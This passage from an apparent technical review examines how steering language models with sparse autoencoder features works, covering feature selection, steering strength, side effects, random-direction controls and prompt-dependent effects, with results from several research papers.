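Wang and colleagues also propose a way to select features without considering their meaning. They amplify a feature, measure how much the average log-probability of the most likely next tokens changes, and select features with a large change in either direction. Average steering scores for the three models rose from 0.13–0.17 without selection to 0.29–0.40, compared with 0.23–0.29 for selection by output score. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over selection by output score, but the model averages rise by only 13% to 41%. The comparison also favored their method, because they tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best. Still, the method found features that express the concept better,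 even though its measure makes no reference to the concept. Many of the rejected features may have had too little effect on the output for their labels to matter.

The paper's abstract states that interpretability and steering are no longer linked among these selected features. The evidence is a correlation of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection. This gain doesn't measure how well the selected features steer, since an SAE that already steered well has less room for a large percentage gain. The result shows that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit from selection, but interpretability could still be related to how well they steer afterward.

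### Predicting steerability from geometry

Output scores require running the model. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, asked whether the SAE's weights alone can predict how hard a feature is to steer. They used two measures of how crowded a feature's surroundings are:

- Maximum cosine similarity is the cosine between the feature's decoder direction and its nearest neighbour's. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
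- Neighbour density is the average cosine with the 50 nearest neighbours.

To study refusal, the researchers chose features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text, discarded those that barely changed the next-token probabilities, and steered the model with the rest on 100 safety-related prompts. They defined a feature's steerability as the lowest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points.

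Features with more close neighbours tended to need less steering strength. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the rank correlation between neighbour density and required strength was −0.55 across the 73 features that reached the threshold. It was −0.29 and −0.51 in two layers of Gemma-2-2B, and around −0.2 in two layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The geometric measures and a third measure, based on which features are active together, also helped separate easy features from hard ones. Given one of each, they ranked the easy one first between 61% and 82% of the time, depending on the model and layer. However, they explained almost none of the variation in required strength, so a researcher could use them to decide which features to try first but not to choose a strength.

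Labels often fail to predict steering effects probably because steering one feature also moves the activation along similar features' directions. If two decoder directions of length one have cosine c, adding α times the first moves the activation by αc along the second. In layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine between a feature's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours was 0.21, so a push of 5 along one feature's direction also moves the activation by about 1 along each neighbour's, on average. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbours of easily steered features were about 3.4 times as aligned with the average refusal direction as those of hard-to-steer features. Refusals that researchers attribute to one feature may therefore come partly from its neighbours, whose labels the researchers may not have read.

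These results cover only one behaviour, refusal, and the relationship did not hold in every case. It disappeared in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, where steering produced a lot of broken text. On Qwen3-8B, it was absent among features that reached the threshold and reversed in the full sample, where crowded features tended to need more strength. In a check, the keyword-based refusal detector missed 42.5% of refusals. All 300 features reached the threshold on Llama, but there were no random directions for comparison, so it is hard to know how much of this was specific to refusal features.

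Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) studies these effects in 300 features per model. It tests steering on a mix of texts that strongly activate the feature, random texts, and texts where the feature is inactive, to cover both natural and less natural conditions.

### One feature, several concepts

A label usually names one concept. It may accurately describe the inputs that activate the feature and correctly predict that steering will increase that concept, yet omit most of what steering changes.

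Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured such omissions using a grammar that generates English sentences with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B as the models processed these sentences. The features looked cleanly separated when judged by their activations, since most responded to only one concept. However, each concept was spread over many features, and probes kept improving noticeably until they could use at least ten of them.

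The researchers then steered with the feature that contributed most to each concept. They set it to five times its highest value in the training data and used probes on the model's last layer to see which concepts had changed. The selectivity score is

selectivity = |change in log-probability of the target| / sum of |changes in log-probability of values of the other concepts|

Steering usually increased the target concept, but it also changed the others. Across two models, three types of SAE and two training conditions, average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve cases. At 0.25, the unrelated changes add up to four times the intended one. That total is spread over seven to nine values, such as "past tense" or "science", so each moves about half as much as the target on average. A few features did much better, and the most selective one in each case scored between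 0.61 and 2.74.

Steering two features together changed the probe readings by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00. At least at this strength, researchers can therefore predict a pair's effects, including its side effects, from each feature's measured effects on all four concepts, but not from the labels alone.

The experiment shows that a feature can respond to one concept and affect several. A steering test that measures only whether the target concept increased would miss the effects on the others. However, the experiment tested only four concepts, in artificial sentences, and its probes may detect effects that are not visible in generated text.

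Steering can also reduce a model's general ability. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplified a refusal feature in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini. The model then refused safe prompts more often and scored lower on tests of factual recall and reasoning. It did not refuse any of the test questions, so refusals did not cause the lower scores. Steering with an unrelated feature caused similar losses, so some of the damage seems to come from changing the model's activations at all, whatever the feature's label.

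### Steering as a check on labels

Anthropic wrote in an October 2024 study that it had turned features of Claude 3 Sonnet up and down "to verify our feature interpretations", and that the promising results led it to test steering on social bias. It found that a feature for neutrality and impartiality could reduce bias scores, but also that steering sometimes had off-target effects. According to Ronge and colleagues, Anthropic treated automatic labels as hypotheses in the study and warned that features with labels related to discrimination may not raise or lower discrimination predictably. Some labels do not even suggest a direction. Durmus and colleagues' *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (2024) lists a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness", a label that leaves open whether amplifying the feature should make the model more or less biased.

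The study also looked for steering strengths that leave the model's abilities intact. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, strengths between −5 and 5 had no significant effect on accuracy across the 29 features. Such a range is useful only if steering within it also produces the intended effect. Ronge and colleagues object that the MMLU result does not show this, because a feature with hardly any influence on the model would also leave scores unchanged.

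Ronge and colleagues then tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs for all 32 layers, each with 32,768 features. The model o4-mini had written the feature labels from texts that activated each feature. The researchers generated 70 tokens per prompt at temperature 0.5. In the main text, they describe steering as increasing a feature's current value by a multiple of itself, which would have no effect where the feature is inactive. In the appendix, they instead describe multiplying the feature's vector by the steering strength, which fits their results better.

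### Labels that held up

The basic results did replicate. A layer-18 feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese, and was more active in sentences closer to the topic. Without steering, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with a margarita; at strength 2, it continued with coffee. On a prompt about a Swedish breakfast that called for coffee, steering at strength −2 changed "100% Arabica coffee" to "100% natural".

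Steering with more abstract features also produced effects that matched their labels. A feature for regret and sadness, at strength 10, made the model continue "The best thing that ever happened to me was" with a story about going blind. A feature for lists, at strength 15, changed a description of photosynthesis into a lettered list of pigments.

Some labels fit a feature's steering effect even though its activations gave reason to doubt them. One feature had a label about weight loss but was by far most active on the special token that marks the start of a text. Suppressing it still changed a New Year's goal from exercise to reading 50 books.

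### Labels that steering exposed

Another feature, in layer 29, was labeled "references to coffee". It was active on the token "coff", which appears in "coffeeshop" and "coffin", but not on the word "coffee" in running text, which is its own token. The researchers gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something into the ground. The next word was "coffin" without steering and "casket" at strength −20. Steering changed the word but kept the meaning, so the feature apparently concerned the spelling "coff".

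A standard steering test would not have revealed this. Amplifying the same feature at strength 10 on "My favorite drink is" produced a fluent paragraph about black coffee, as the label predicts. The funeral prompt was more informative because the label predicts no effect there.

The same thing happened with a feature labeled "the word 'Morocco'" and related concepts. Amplifying it on a prompt about a North African country changed the model's output from Algeria to Morocco. On "My day starts", amplifying it made the model write "morning" repeatedly and never mention Morocco. The feature was also active on "morsel" and "morals", so it seems to track the letters "mor".

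A third label, "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", was too narrow. The feature was also active on "exposure" in photography, and suppressing it removed the word from a description of camera settings. Ronge and colleagues leave open whether the feature mixes several concepts or the label is wrong. Steering helped to reveal that the label was too narrow, which counts in favour of using it to check labels. It worked because the researchers already had activation data that suggested other interpretations, and they chose prompts to distinguish between them.

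### One label, several effects

Over 150 features in the 32 SAEs have labels that mention coffee. Three of them, in different layers, share the exact label "references to coffee". Amplifying each one on "My favorite drink is" gave different results:

| Strength | Layer 6 | Layer 19 | Layer 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Margarita, then coffee drinks | Margarita and mojitos | Margarita and mojitos |
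| 5 | Broken text repeating "coffee" | Fluent text about coffee | Margarita and mojitos |
| 10 | Broken text | Fluent text about coffee | Fluent text about coffee |
| 20 | Broken text | "A cup of black, with a bit of cream" | Fluent text about coffee |
| 30 | Fragments of words | Broken text about shops and beans | Fluent text about coffee |

A researcher who tested all three features at strength 5 would conclude that one breaks the model, one works and one does nothing. Part of this difference may come from scale, because the same strength changes activations proportionally more in layers where their norm is smaller. So the table alone doesn't prove that the features have different meanings. The funeral prompt is better evidence that the layer-29 feature has a different meaning.

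Features within a single layer were also hard to tell apart by their labels. Layer 18 has five features with labels about coffee, such as "references to cafes and coffee culture". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label and compared how active the five features were on them. Only two of the five sets activated their intended feature more strongly than the other four. Steering did separate some of these features. Steering with the "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" feature changed the favourite drink the model named to cold water at strength 5 and to wine at strength 10. This feature was active after phrases like "cup of", including in "cup of poison", but not on "coffee" alone.

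### Tennis, tea and robins

In other cases, steering produced output that was related to the feature's label but didn't match it. A layer-16 feature for tennis changed the completion of "My favorite sport is" from baseball to soccer at strength 1, and to tennis at strength 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee produced coffee at strength 5 and hot tea at 6, and the text broke down at 8. A feature for "pigeons and airborne topics" changed the model's example of a bird from a hummingbird to an American robin at strengths 2, 5 and 10, but never to a pigeon.

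Chance could account for some of this. The researchers report fixing the random seed, but their unsteered continuations of "My favorite drink is" still differ between tables, with mojito recipes in one and memories of drinking mojitos in another. If unsteered output varies that much, the switch from baseball to soccer at the lowest strength could have little to do with tennis. Repeated sampling would show whether it does. Chance is a less likely explanation for the robin, because it appeared at all three strengths.

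The robin example also shows how much a judge's conclusion depends on which part of the output they read. Ronge and colleagues call the accompanying facts correct, but at strength 10 the text gives the robin a wingspan of 97 centimetres, more than double the real figure. A judge who checked only the species would conclude that increasing the strength had no effect.

Ronge and colleagues present all these cases as examples and do not estimate how common such failures are. They chose the features and prompts themselves, on one model with one family of SAEs. They argue that even a few easily found failures are unacceptable in safety-critical uses. This standard is reasonable for controlling a deployed model, but less so for research, where a label that is usually right can still save a lot of work.

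They recommend asking first what manipulating a feature does and how reliably researchers can predict the effect, and compare this to approving a drug on evidence from trials without fully understanding how it works. But the 32 SAEs contain about a million features, and steering each one at several strengths and on varied prompts would take a lot of compute. *Qwen-Scope* still recommends using labels from activating texts to find candidates for steering quickly, along with comparing how active each feature is on texts with and without the target property. Using labels to make a shortlist is compatible with everything above, provided that researchers then test the candidates on prompts where the label predicts an effect and on prompts where it predicts none.

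## How steering strength and the choice of controls change the explanation

To find out how far a label depends on the settings of a steering test, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen vary the strength and the comparison together in what they call a steering grid. Its columns are steering strengths, from strong suppression to strong amplification. Its rows are three things to steer with:

- a single feature
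- a joint set, meaning several features steered at once by adding their decoder directions together
- a random direction of matching size.

Each row shows how an effect changes with steering strength, which is called a dose-response curve. Comparing rows for pushes of the same size shows whether the effect depends on the feature or whether any push that large would produce it.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen filled in grids for three chat models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using features linked to one odd behaviour. These models keep using the same narrow vocabulary when asked open-ended questions about what fascinates them. About 82% of Qwen's answers to these questions contained at least one of eight words, including "consciousness" and "reality", compared with 0.3% of its answers to practical requests. The researchers picked SAE features that were much more active on the introspective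 answers, and labelled each feature based on the answers that activated it most.

### A feature whose effect changes with strength

The researchers labelled one Qwen feature "AI self-disclaimer" because its top answers typically opened with a statement that the model has no personal thoughts or emotions. If the label is right, suppressing the feature should make disclaimers rarer and amplifying it should not. They asked eight questions about the model's identity and sampled twelve answers to each at every strength. Without steering, 87.5% of answers contained a disclaimer (95% confidence interval 79–93%). Suppression lowered the rate to 72.9% at −500 and 3.1% at −1000, as expected. But amplification also lowered it, to 34.4% at +500 and 0% at +1000.

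At +500, the model adopted a contemplative voice. Asked whether it was sentient, it replied, "I am deep in contemplation and introspection." Words typical of this voice rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred. Suppressing the feature would have confirmed its label, but a researcher who had only amplified it would have written a different one. Eight other introspective prompts showed the same pattern, though disclaimers were less common to begin with, falling from 23% of unsteered answers to 2% at +500.

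Amplification contradicted the label the researchers were using, but the result was surprising partly because of that label. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also gave the feature's four top answers to Claude Opus 4.7, without saying where they came from. In two independent runs, it described the answers as introspective reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. That description fits the contemplative voice rather well, so with a better label from the same texts, the researchers might have predicted much of the effect.

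The Gemma case is cleaner because the text stays fluent. The feature was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" plus comparisons with humans. On three introspective prompts, 97.2% of unsteered answers contained a disclaimer and 5.6% used a collective "we". At −200, all 36 answers used the collective "we", which the label doesn't mention. Disclaimers still appeared in 61.1% of these answers, so the "we" voice occurred more often with a disclaimer than without one. Moderate amplification left the disclaimer rate at 97.2%, and the rate fell only at +400, where the text was breaking down. Gemma's feature therefore shows that a label can be incomplete, but not that amplification can reverse the labelled effect.

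Two other Qwen features serve as comparisons. For one labelled "humans creating art", the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500, then fell to 91.7% at +1000, which is close to a steady increase. For one labelled "metaphysical questions", the share was 48.6% without steering, 51.4% at +500 and 1.4% at +1000. However, 88.9% of the outputs at +1000 were word loops or nonsense, and a drop suggests a second effect only if the text is still coherent.

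### Telling a new effect from broken text

Simple rules for spotting broken text can easily miss it. The loop detector in this study flags an output that has fewer than 20 characters, repeats a word six times in a row, or repeats a character 21 times in a row. It flagged nothing at +500 for Qwen's disclaimer feature, even though most of those answers kept repeating phrases such as "the nature of self-examination". None of the rules applied because no single word repeated back to back.

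Another common check asks how unlikely the steered text is according to the unsteered model. The usual measure is the average negative log-likelihood per token:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

A high value means surprising text, which researchers often take as a sign of damage. But repeated phrases get a low value because they are easy to predict, while a fluent answer in an unexpected voice gets a high one. The disclaimer feature's outputs at +500 had 6.8 times the unsteered value, while another feature's strings of single words separated by commas had only 1.3 times. A filter that rejects everything above twice the unsteered value would keep those strings and discard the disclaimer feature's change of voice.

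Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measure lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words. If a ten-word sentence appears six times, the ratio is at most 10/60, or 0.17. They divide the average ratio for steered answers by the average for unsteered answers to the same prompts, so a result of 1 means the steered answers are as varied as the unsteered ones. They count an answer as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its own ratio of different words to total words is above 0.60.

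| Feature and strength | Flagged by loop detector | Diversity relative to no steering | Intact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen disclaimer feature, −500 | 0% | 0.94 | 89.6% |
| Qwen disclaimer feature, +500 | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen disclaimer feature, +1000 | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |
| Gemma disclaimer feature, −200 | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| Gemma disclaimer feature, −400 | 13.9% | 0.36 | 0% |
| Llama "AI capabilities" feature, +10, practical requests | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

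By this standard, only 12 of Qwen's 96 answers at +500 were intact, compared with 89 without steering. The Llama feature's label held up. Amplifying the feature put its typical vocabulary into 50–80% of answers to practical requests, depending on the request, and the text remained fluent.

Diversity can't replace the loop detector, because nonsense can be varied. When the researchers suppressed one set of three unrelated Qwen features, diversity rose to 1.17 even though the loop detector flagged 54.2% of outputs. They set the 0.60 threshold by inspection and did not check it against human ratings.

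### How common such changes are

Nobody knows how often a feature's effect changes like this. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance. A feature passed if, at some strength, words typical of its top answers became much rarer while the loop detector and the NLL stayed within limits. Across 12,000 outputs, one of the 50 passed (2%, interval 0.4–10.5%), the feature that produced comma-separated words. The rule would have missed the disclaimer feature, because its NLL was too high and its typical words became more common under amplification.

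A second search ranked outputs by how much their nouns differed from those in unsteered text. AI reviewers rejected all ten of the highest-ranked outputs as broken text. These presumably included the study's main Qwen example, the disclaimer feature at +500, which ranked second.

These results are stronger evidence about Qwen than about features in general. At steering strengths that change Qwen's vocabulary, the model already repeats phrases, so there is little coherent text in which a second effect could appear. Gemma and Llama stay fluent at strengths that change their vocabulary, but the researchers did not screen them. The evidence also covers only one class of behaviour, and features tied to facts or skills may respond differently.

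### Why more strength can weaken an effect

A rise and fall with strength does not require anything unusual about the feature. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model in which logits depend linearly on the activation. Adding α times a steering vector then changes the probability of token t from p(t) to

pα(t) = p(t) e^(αM(t)) / Σ p(s) e^(αM(s))

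where M(t) measures how strongly the vector promotes token t, and the sum runs over all tokens s. A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. But greater strength shifts probability to the most promoted tokens, which raises that average. Nearly every other token eventually falls below it and becomes less likely again.

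Suppose a steering vector for joy acts on a vocabulary of three words, with M = 0 for "the", 1 for "nice" and 2 for "ecstatic":

| Strength | "the" | "nice" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% |

The same vector seems to make the model say "nice" at strength 2 and suppress the word at strength 6. Something similar could explain why the tennis feature in Ronge and colleagues' tests produced soccer before tennis, if that was not chance. It could also explain why contemplative words displaced Qwen's disclaimers, but nobody has tested this.

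Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in eleven language models, using steering vectors for twelve concepts such as joy and evil. The strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt. They also show that extreme strengths produce the same output for every prompt, because the final normalisation keeps only the activation's direction and the logits approach those of the steering vector alone. An explanation based on such outputs describes the tokens a direction promotes, not how the model uses it in context. At strengths near zero, the model's average prediction error grows with the square of the strength, so doubling a small strength roughly quadruples the increase in error. The theory covers steering vectors built by averaging, and the researchers leave SAE features to future work.

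Measuring steering's effect and its damage separately helps to interpret a dose-response curve. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) score a model on pairs of prewritten answers, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. "Preference" is how much more probability the model assigns to the first answer than to the second, and "utility" reflects how much it assigns to either. On Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, preference at first grew roughly in proportion to steering strength, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering grew stronger in either direction. Because preference compares two fixed answers, it can keep rising after the model's own text has begun to deteriorate. Xu and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to activations leaving their usual region.

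The curve's shape also limits what an effect at one strength can show about effects at others. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) notes that an effect measured at one strength gives the curve's slope only if the response is proportional, and its own fits are inconsistent with that. Reusing a set of strengths in another layer is no safer. Khan and colleagues found that the same settings steered Gemma-2-2B about 2.5 times as strongly in layer 24 as in layer 22, because activations are longer in layer 24, and they attribute the broken text in that layer to this difference. Staying within a range that preserves test accuracy, as Anthropic did with Claude 3 Sonnet, limits such damage. But Gemma's collective voice appeared in fluent text, so an effect can also change within a range that looks safe.

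### Features that matter only together

Testing features one at a time can miss effects that appear when several change at once. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took three Qwen features, labelled "philosophy of mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them at −500 left practical answers intact. When they suppressed all three at the same strength, the model wrote a recipe headed "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" that kept the usual layout but had codes such as "Vc. 100+" in place of the content. A detector for such placeholder codes flagged 7 of 72 outputs (9.7%, interval 4.8–18.7%), including 4 of 12 recipes. Many of the others were damaged in less distinctive ways, and only 11% of all outputs were intact.

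The researchers conclude that the model can replace any one of these features with the other two, but needs at least some of them to fill a text with sensible content. One problem with this conclusion is that steering three features at the same strength is also a bigger push. The cosines between their decoder directions are −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11, so the sum of the three directions has length

√(3 + 2(−0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)) ≈ 1.91

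Joint steering at −500 therefore pushes about as hard as steering one feature at −956. Steering the philosophy feature alone at −1000 produced placeholder codes in 1 of 90 outputs (1.1%, interval 0.2–6.0%). That is well below 9.7%, but the intervals overlap slightly.

The choice of comparison matters even more with amplification. Joint steering at +500 put philosophical words into 32 of 36 practical answers (89%). The philosophy feature alone did so in 0 of 45 answers at +500, but in 25 of 45 (56%) at +1000, where the push was about as large as in joint steering. The features therefore seem to work only together when the comparison matches steering strength, but not when it matches the size of the push.

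On Gemma, too, the size of the push may account for much of the effect of joint steering. Joint steering at +200 broke 58.3% of practical answers, while steering a single feature at +200 broke none. But the joint push was about 345 units long, and steering the single feature at +400 broke 38.9%.

The finding clearly failed to replicate in full on Llama. Joint suppression at −10 broke 5 of 24 practical answers, compared with none of 30 for a single feature at −10. When the researchers matched the size of the push, the single feature broke 3 of 24, and diversity was about equally low in both conditions (0.27 for the single feature and 0.30 for the joint set). They accept that joint suppression added nothing beyond a larger push. Under amplification, however, joint steering reduced diversity to 0.42, compared with 0.79 for a single feature at matched size. They had predicted that the joint effect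 on Llama would appear only under amplification, but it appeared in both directions.

Which three features the researchers suppress does matter, because the original set causes an unusual kind of damage, though not an unusual amount. They tried five other sets of three Qwen features, with pushes of equal size, and none of the 360 outputs contained placeholder codes. These sets still did damage, since the loop detector flagged between 8.3% and 54.2% of their outputs, compared with 4.2% for the original set.

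Even so, this does not show that Qwen needs the three features to write a recipe. The researchers chose features that are much more active on introspective answers than on practical ones, so there is probably little activation to remove on a recipe prompt. Steering at −500 would then mostly add the opposite of each feature's direction. Setting all three features to zero would test more directly whether recipes depend on them.

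### Why removing one component can look harmless

Removing a component entirely can also misrepresent its importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied how four chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Besides deleting these neurons, the researchers set them to values along a scale λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value it takes for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two. Setting a neuron to zero or to its average corresponds to a different λ for each prompt, so conventional ablation amounts to steering at an uncontrolled strength.

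Between λ = 1 and λ = −1, the contribution E of a later component to the verdict followed nearly a straight line:

E(λ) = a + γλ

Here a and γ are constants for that component. Of the 81 later components that these neurons could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. These 52 counteract the neurons' signal, so when the researchers weakened the signal, the opposition weakened too and made up for part of the loss. The model therefore seems to repair itself, although no backup has switched on, and the deleted neuron looks less important than it was. Beyond λ = −1 the response levelled off, so effects measured far outside the natural range don't follow the same linear trend.

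In models with two main neurons, changing both slightly at the same time shifted later components by more than the sum of the shifts from changing each one alone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) similarly cites work in which removing components together revealed redundancy that did not show up when they were removed one at a time. These studies support testing features jointly, but Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and other components defined by the model's weights, not SAE features.

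### Random directions as controls

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen match their random directions to the features by how much steering lengthens the activation and by the cosine between the activation before and after steering. On Qwen, joint suppression at −500, the philosophy feature at −1000 and random directions at −1000 all made activations 1.5 to 1.6 times as long, with a cosine of 0.64. Placeholder codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 outputs from 50 random directions (0.25%, interval 0.11–0.54%), compared with 7 of 72 under joint suppression. On the recipe prompt alone, they appeared in 2 of 400 outputs with random directions and 4 of 12 under joint suppression. The six random cases included ordinary phrases such as "fiscal year (FY)", so the true rate for random directions is probably lower.

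According to the paper's abstract, feature directions damage unrelated tasks but matched random directions do not. For Qwen, this is true only of the placeholder codes. With random directions, the loop detector flagged 8.5% of outputs, twice the rate for joint suppression, and diversity fell to 0.65, the same as for the philosophy feature.

The contrast is clearer on the other two models. On Gemma, joint amplification broke 21 of 36 practical answers (58.3%, interval 42.2–72.9%), while random directions of the same size broke 2 of 120 (1.7%, interval 0.5–5.9%). Under suppression of the same size, both rates were low and did not clearly differ. On Llama, random suppression broke none of 120 practical answers and kept diversity at 0.90, while both single and joint suppression caused damage. This finding therefore replicated on all three models, though Gemma and Llama were each tested with only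 five random directions. The intervals are also somewhat too narrow, because they treat answers to the same few prompts as independent.

The control has to cover every strength tested, because the effects of random directions also vary with strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) plots how steering changes sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, alongside the average effect of ten random vectors, which also varied with strength. On Gemma, the effect of steering towards critical personas had moved outside the range of random effects by the time the strength reached +1000.

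Random directions can even have a larger effect than the feature a researcher has selected. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, fine-tuned three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on invented patient records, then looked for SAE features whose suppression would make names, patient numbers, phone numbers and email addresses less likely to leak. They subtracted twice each feature's current contribution, which reverses the contribution, whereas ablation only removes it. Suppression seemed to work in 17 of 36 combinations of model, layer and type of information when judged only by the probability of the private text. Only one combination passed when the researchers also required the private tokens to fall in the model's ranking and the effect on both measures to be at least five times that of a random direction.

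For names in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the selected feature lowered the average log-probability by 2.8, while random directions lowered it by 7.5.

The kind of direction used as a control can also change the conclusion. A vector drawn at random from all possible directions is almost at right angles to those the model normally uses, so Lee and colleagues also tried the decoder directions of 20 other features from the same SAE, scaled to the same size. For names in layer 8 of Llama-3.1-8B, the selected feature had a stronger effect than the ordinary random directions, but 14 of the 20 other features had an even stronger one. In the one combination that passed, names in Llama's layer 16, none of the 20 had an effect close to the selected feature's. Suppressing the selected feature in layer 16 also changed accuracy on three standard tests by at most one percentage point.

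Outperforming other features is a demanding test, but passing it does not show that SAE training found the model's own units. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions whose decoder directions stay random throughout training. According to Lee and colleagues, these baselines can perform about as well as ordinary SAEs on interpretability, concept detection and causal editing.

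### Widening the usable range with Temporal SAEs

If a feature steers well only within a narrow range of strengths, a researcher can easily miss its effect or see only broken text. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) try to widen this range by changing how the SAE learns. They observe that ordinary SAEs often learn features tied to particular tokens, so strong steering just makes the model repeat those tokens. The topic of a text, by contrast, usually stays the same from one token to the next.

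A Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for such lasting content. During training, these features must reconstruct the activation as well as they can by themselves, and the remaining 80% fill in what they miss. For the first group, training also adds a penalty

−log( e^s(z, z₋) / Σ e^s(z, z′) )

where z holds these features' values on one token, z₋ holds their values on the token before it, and s is the cosine similarity. The sum runs over z₋ and the corresponding values z′ from other passages in the training batch. The penalty is small when a token resembles its predecessor more than it resembles text from elsewhere. A second term makes the same comparison starting from the earlier token.

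The researchers steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 features from each of three SAEs, at strengths from 10 to 15,000. Llama 3.3 70B rated how strongly each output contained the labelled concept and how coherent it was. Temporal features gave a better trade-off between the two ratings. They affected the output at lower strengths and kept it coherent at higher ones. In one example, at the highest of three strengths, a temporal feature for medical case reports still produced a case report about a 42-year-old smoker, while a feature for medical research from another SAE produced a long string of digits. At the middle strength, both produced sensible medical text.

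The comparison is not quite like for like because the SAEs do not share features. Bhalla and colleagues matched features by topic and judged each against its own label, but one of the rival SAEs had more specific labels, which are harder to satisfy. Bhalla and colleagues also did not compare the features with random directions or test whether each feature kept the same effect across its wider range.

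Still, the result suggests that the width of the usable range depends partly on how researchers train the SAE. The usual test of labels, which measures how well they predict which texts activate a feature, would not have revealed the difference. On Gemma-2-2B, labels for the Temporal SAE and the two ordinary types trained alongside it all scored 0.83.

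## Why the same feature acts differently from prompt to prompt

Steering the same feature at a fixed strength and layer can still promote different tokens on different prompts, because the later layers process the steering vector together with the activations from the prompt.

### How a fixed push has a variable effect

Ablating a feature always moves the activation along the same line, the feature's decoder direction d, though further on some prompts than on others. Later layers can change the direction of this shift. Attention combines the altered vector with vectors from other token positions, so the result depends on those tokens. Units in the feed-forward layers may respond only when their input passes a threshold, and the ablation can move a unit's input past that threshold on one prompt but not on another.

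Normalisation also makes the effect depend on the rest of the activation. Suppose a model has only two tokens in its vocabulary, and their logits are the two coordinates of the activation after division by its length. Steering adds (1, 0) on both prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation | (3, 4) | (3, −4) |
| Logits without steering | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.60, −0.80) |
| Steered activation | (4, 4) | (4, −4) |
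| Logits with steering | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Change in logits | (+0.11, −0.09) | (+0.11, +0.09) |

The push makes the second token less likely on prompt 1 but raises its logit on prompt 2. The two changes are nearly at right angles (cosine 0.14), even though this toy model has no attention or feed-forward layers.

For small pushes, *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* approximates the change in logits as

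Δ ≈ α J(h) d

Here α is the steering strength, and J(h) is the matrix of how fast each logit changes with each coordinate of the activation. This matrix depends on the prompt, so J(h)d can point in a different direction for each prompt. By the same formula, two different steering directions can have the same effect.

### Measuring how much the effect varies

Hoang and colleagues measure this variation with a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, or FEGA. It takes up to 64 prompts on which a feature is active and runs the later layers twice on each prompt. One run starts from the SAE's approximation of the activation, and the other starts from the same approximation with the feature removed. The difference is the feature's removal effect:

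Δ = (logits without the feature) − (logits with the feature)

Each Δ has one entry per token in the vocabulary. A positive entry means that removing the feature raised the token's logit, so the feature had been suppressing that token. FEGA scales every Δ to length one, which keeps its direction and discards its size. It then averages the cosine between the scaled effects v₁, …, vₙ over all pairs of different prompts:

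C_ray = Σ vᵢ·vₖ / (n(n − 1))

A score of 1 means that removing the feature changes the logits in exactly the same direction on every prompt. Hoang and colleagues call such a pattern a directed ray. If S is the sum of the scaled effects, the score also equals

C_ray = (|S|² − n) / (n(n − 1))

which is easier to work out by hand. Take four prompts, with effects (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1). Their sum is (2, 2), so |S|² = 8 and C_ray = (8 − 4)/12 = 1/3. Two of the six pairs agree perfectly, and the other four are at right angles. Now suppose the effects are (1, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0). They sum to zero, so C_ray = (0 − 4)/12 = −1/3. This feature always acts on the same token, but it promotes that token on half of the prompts and suppresses it on the other half.

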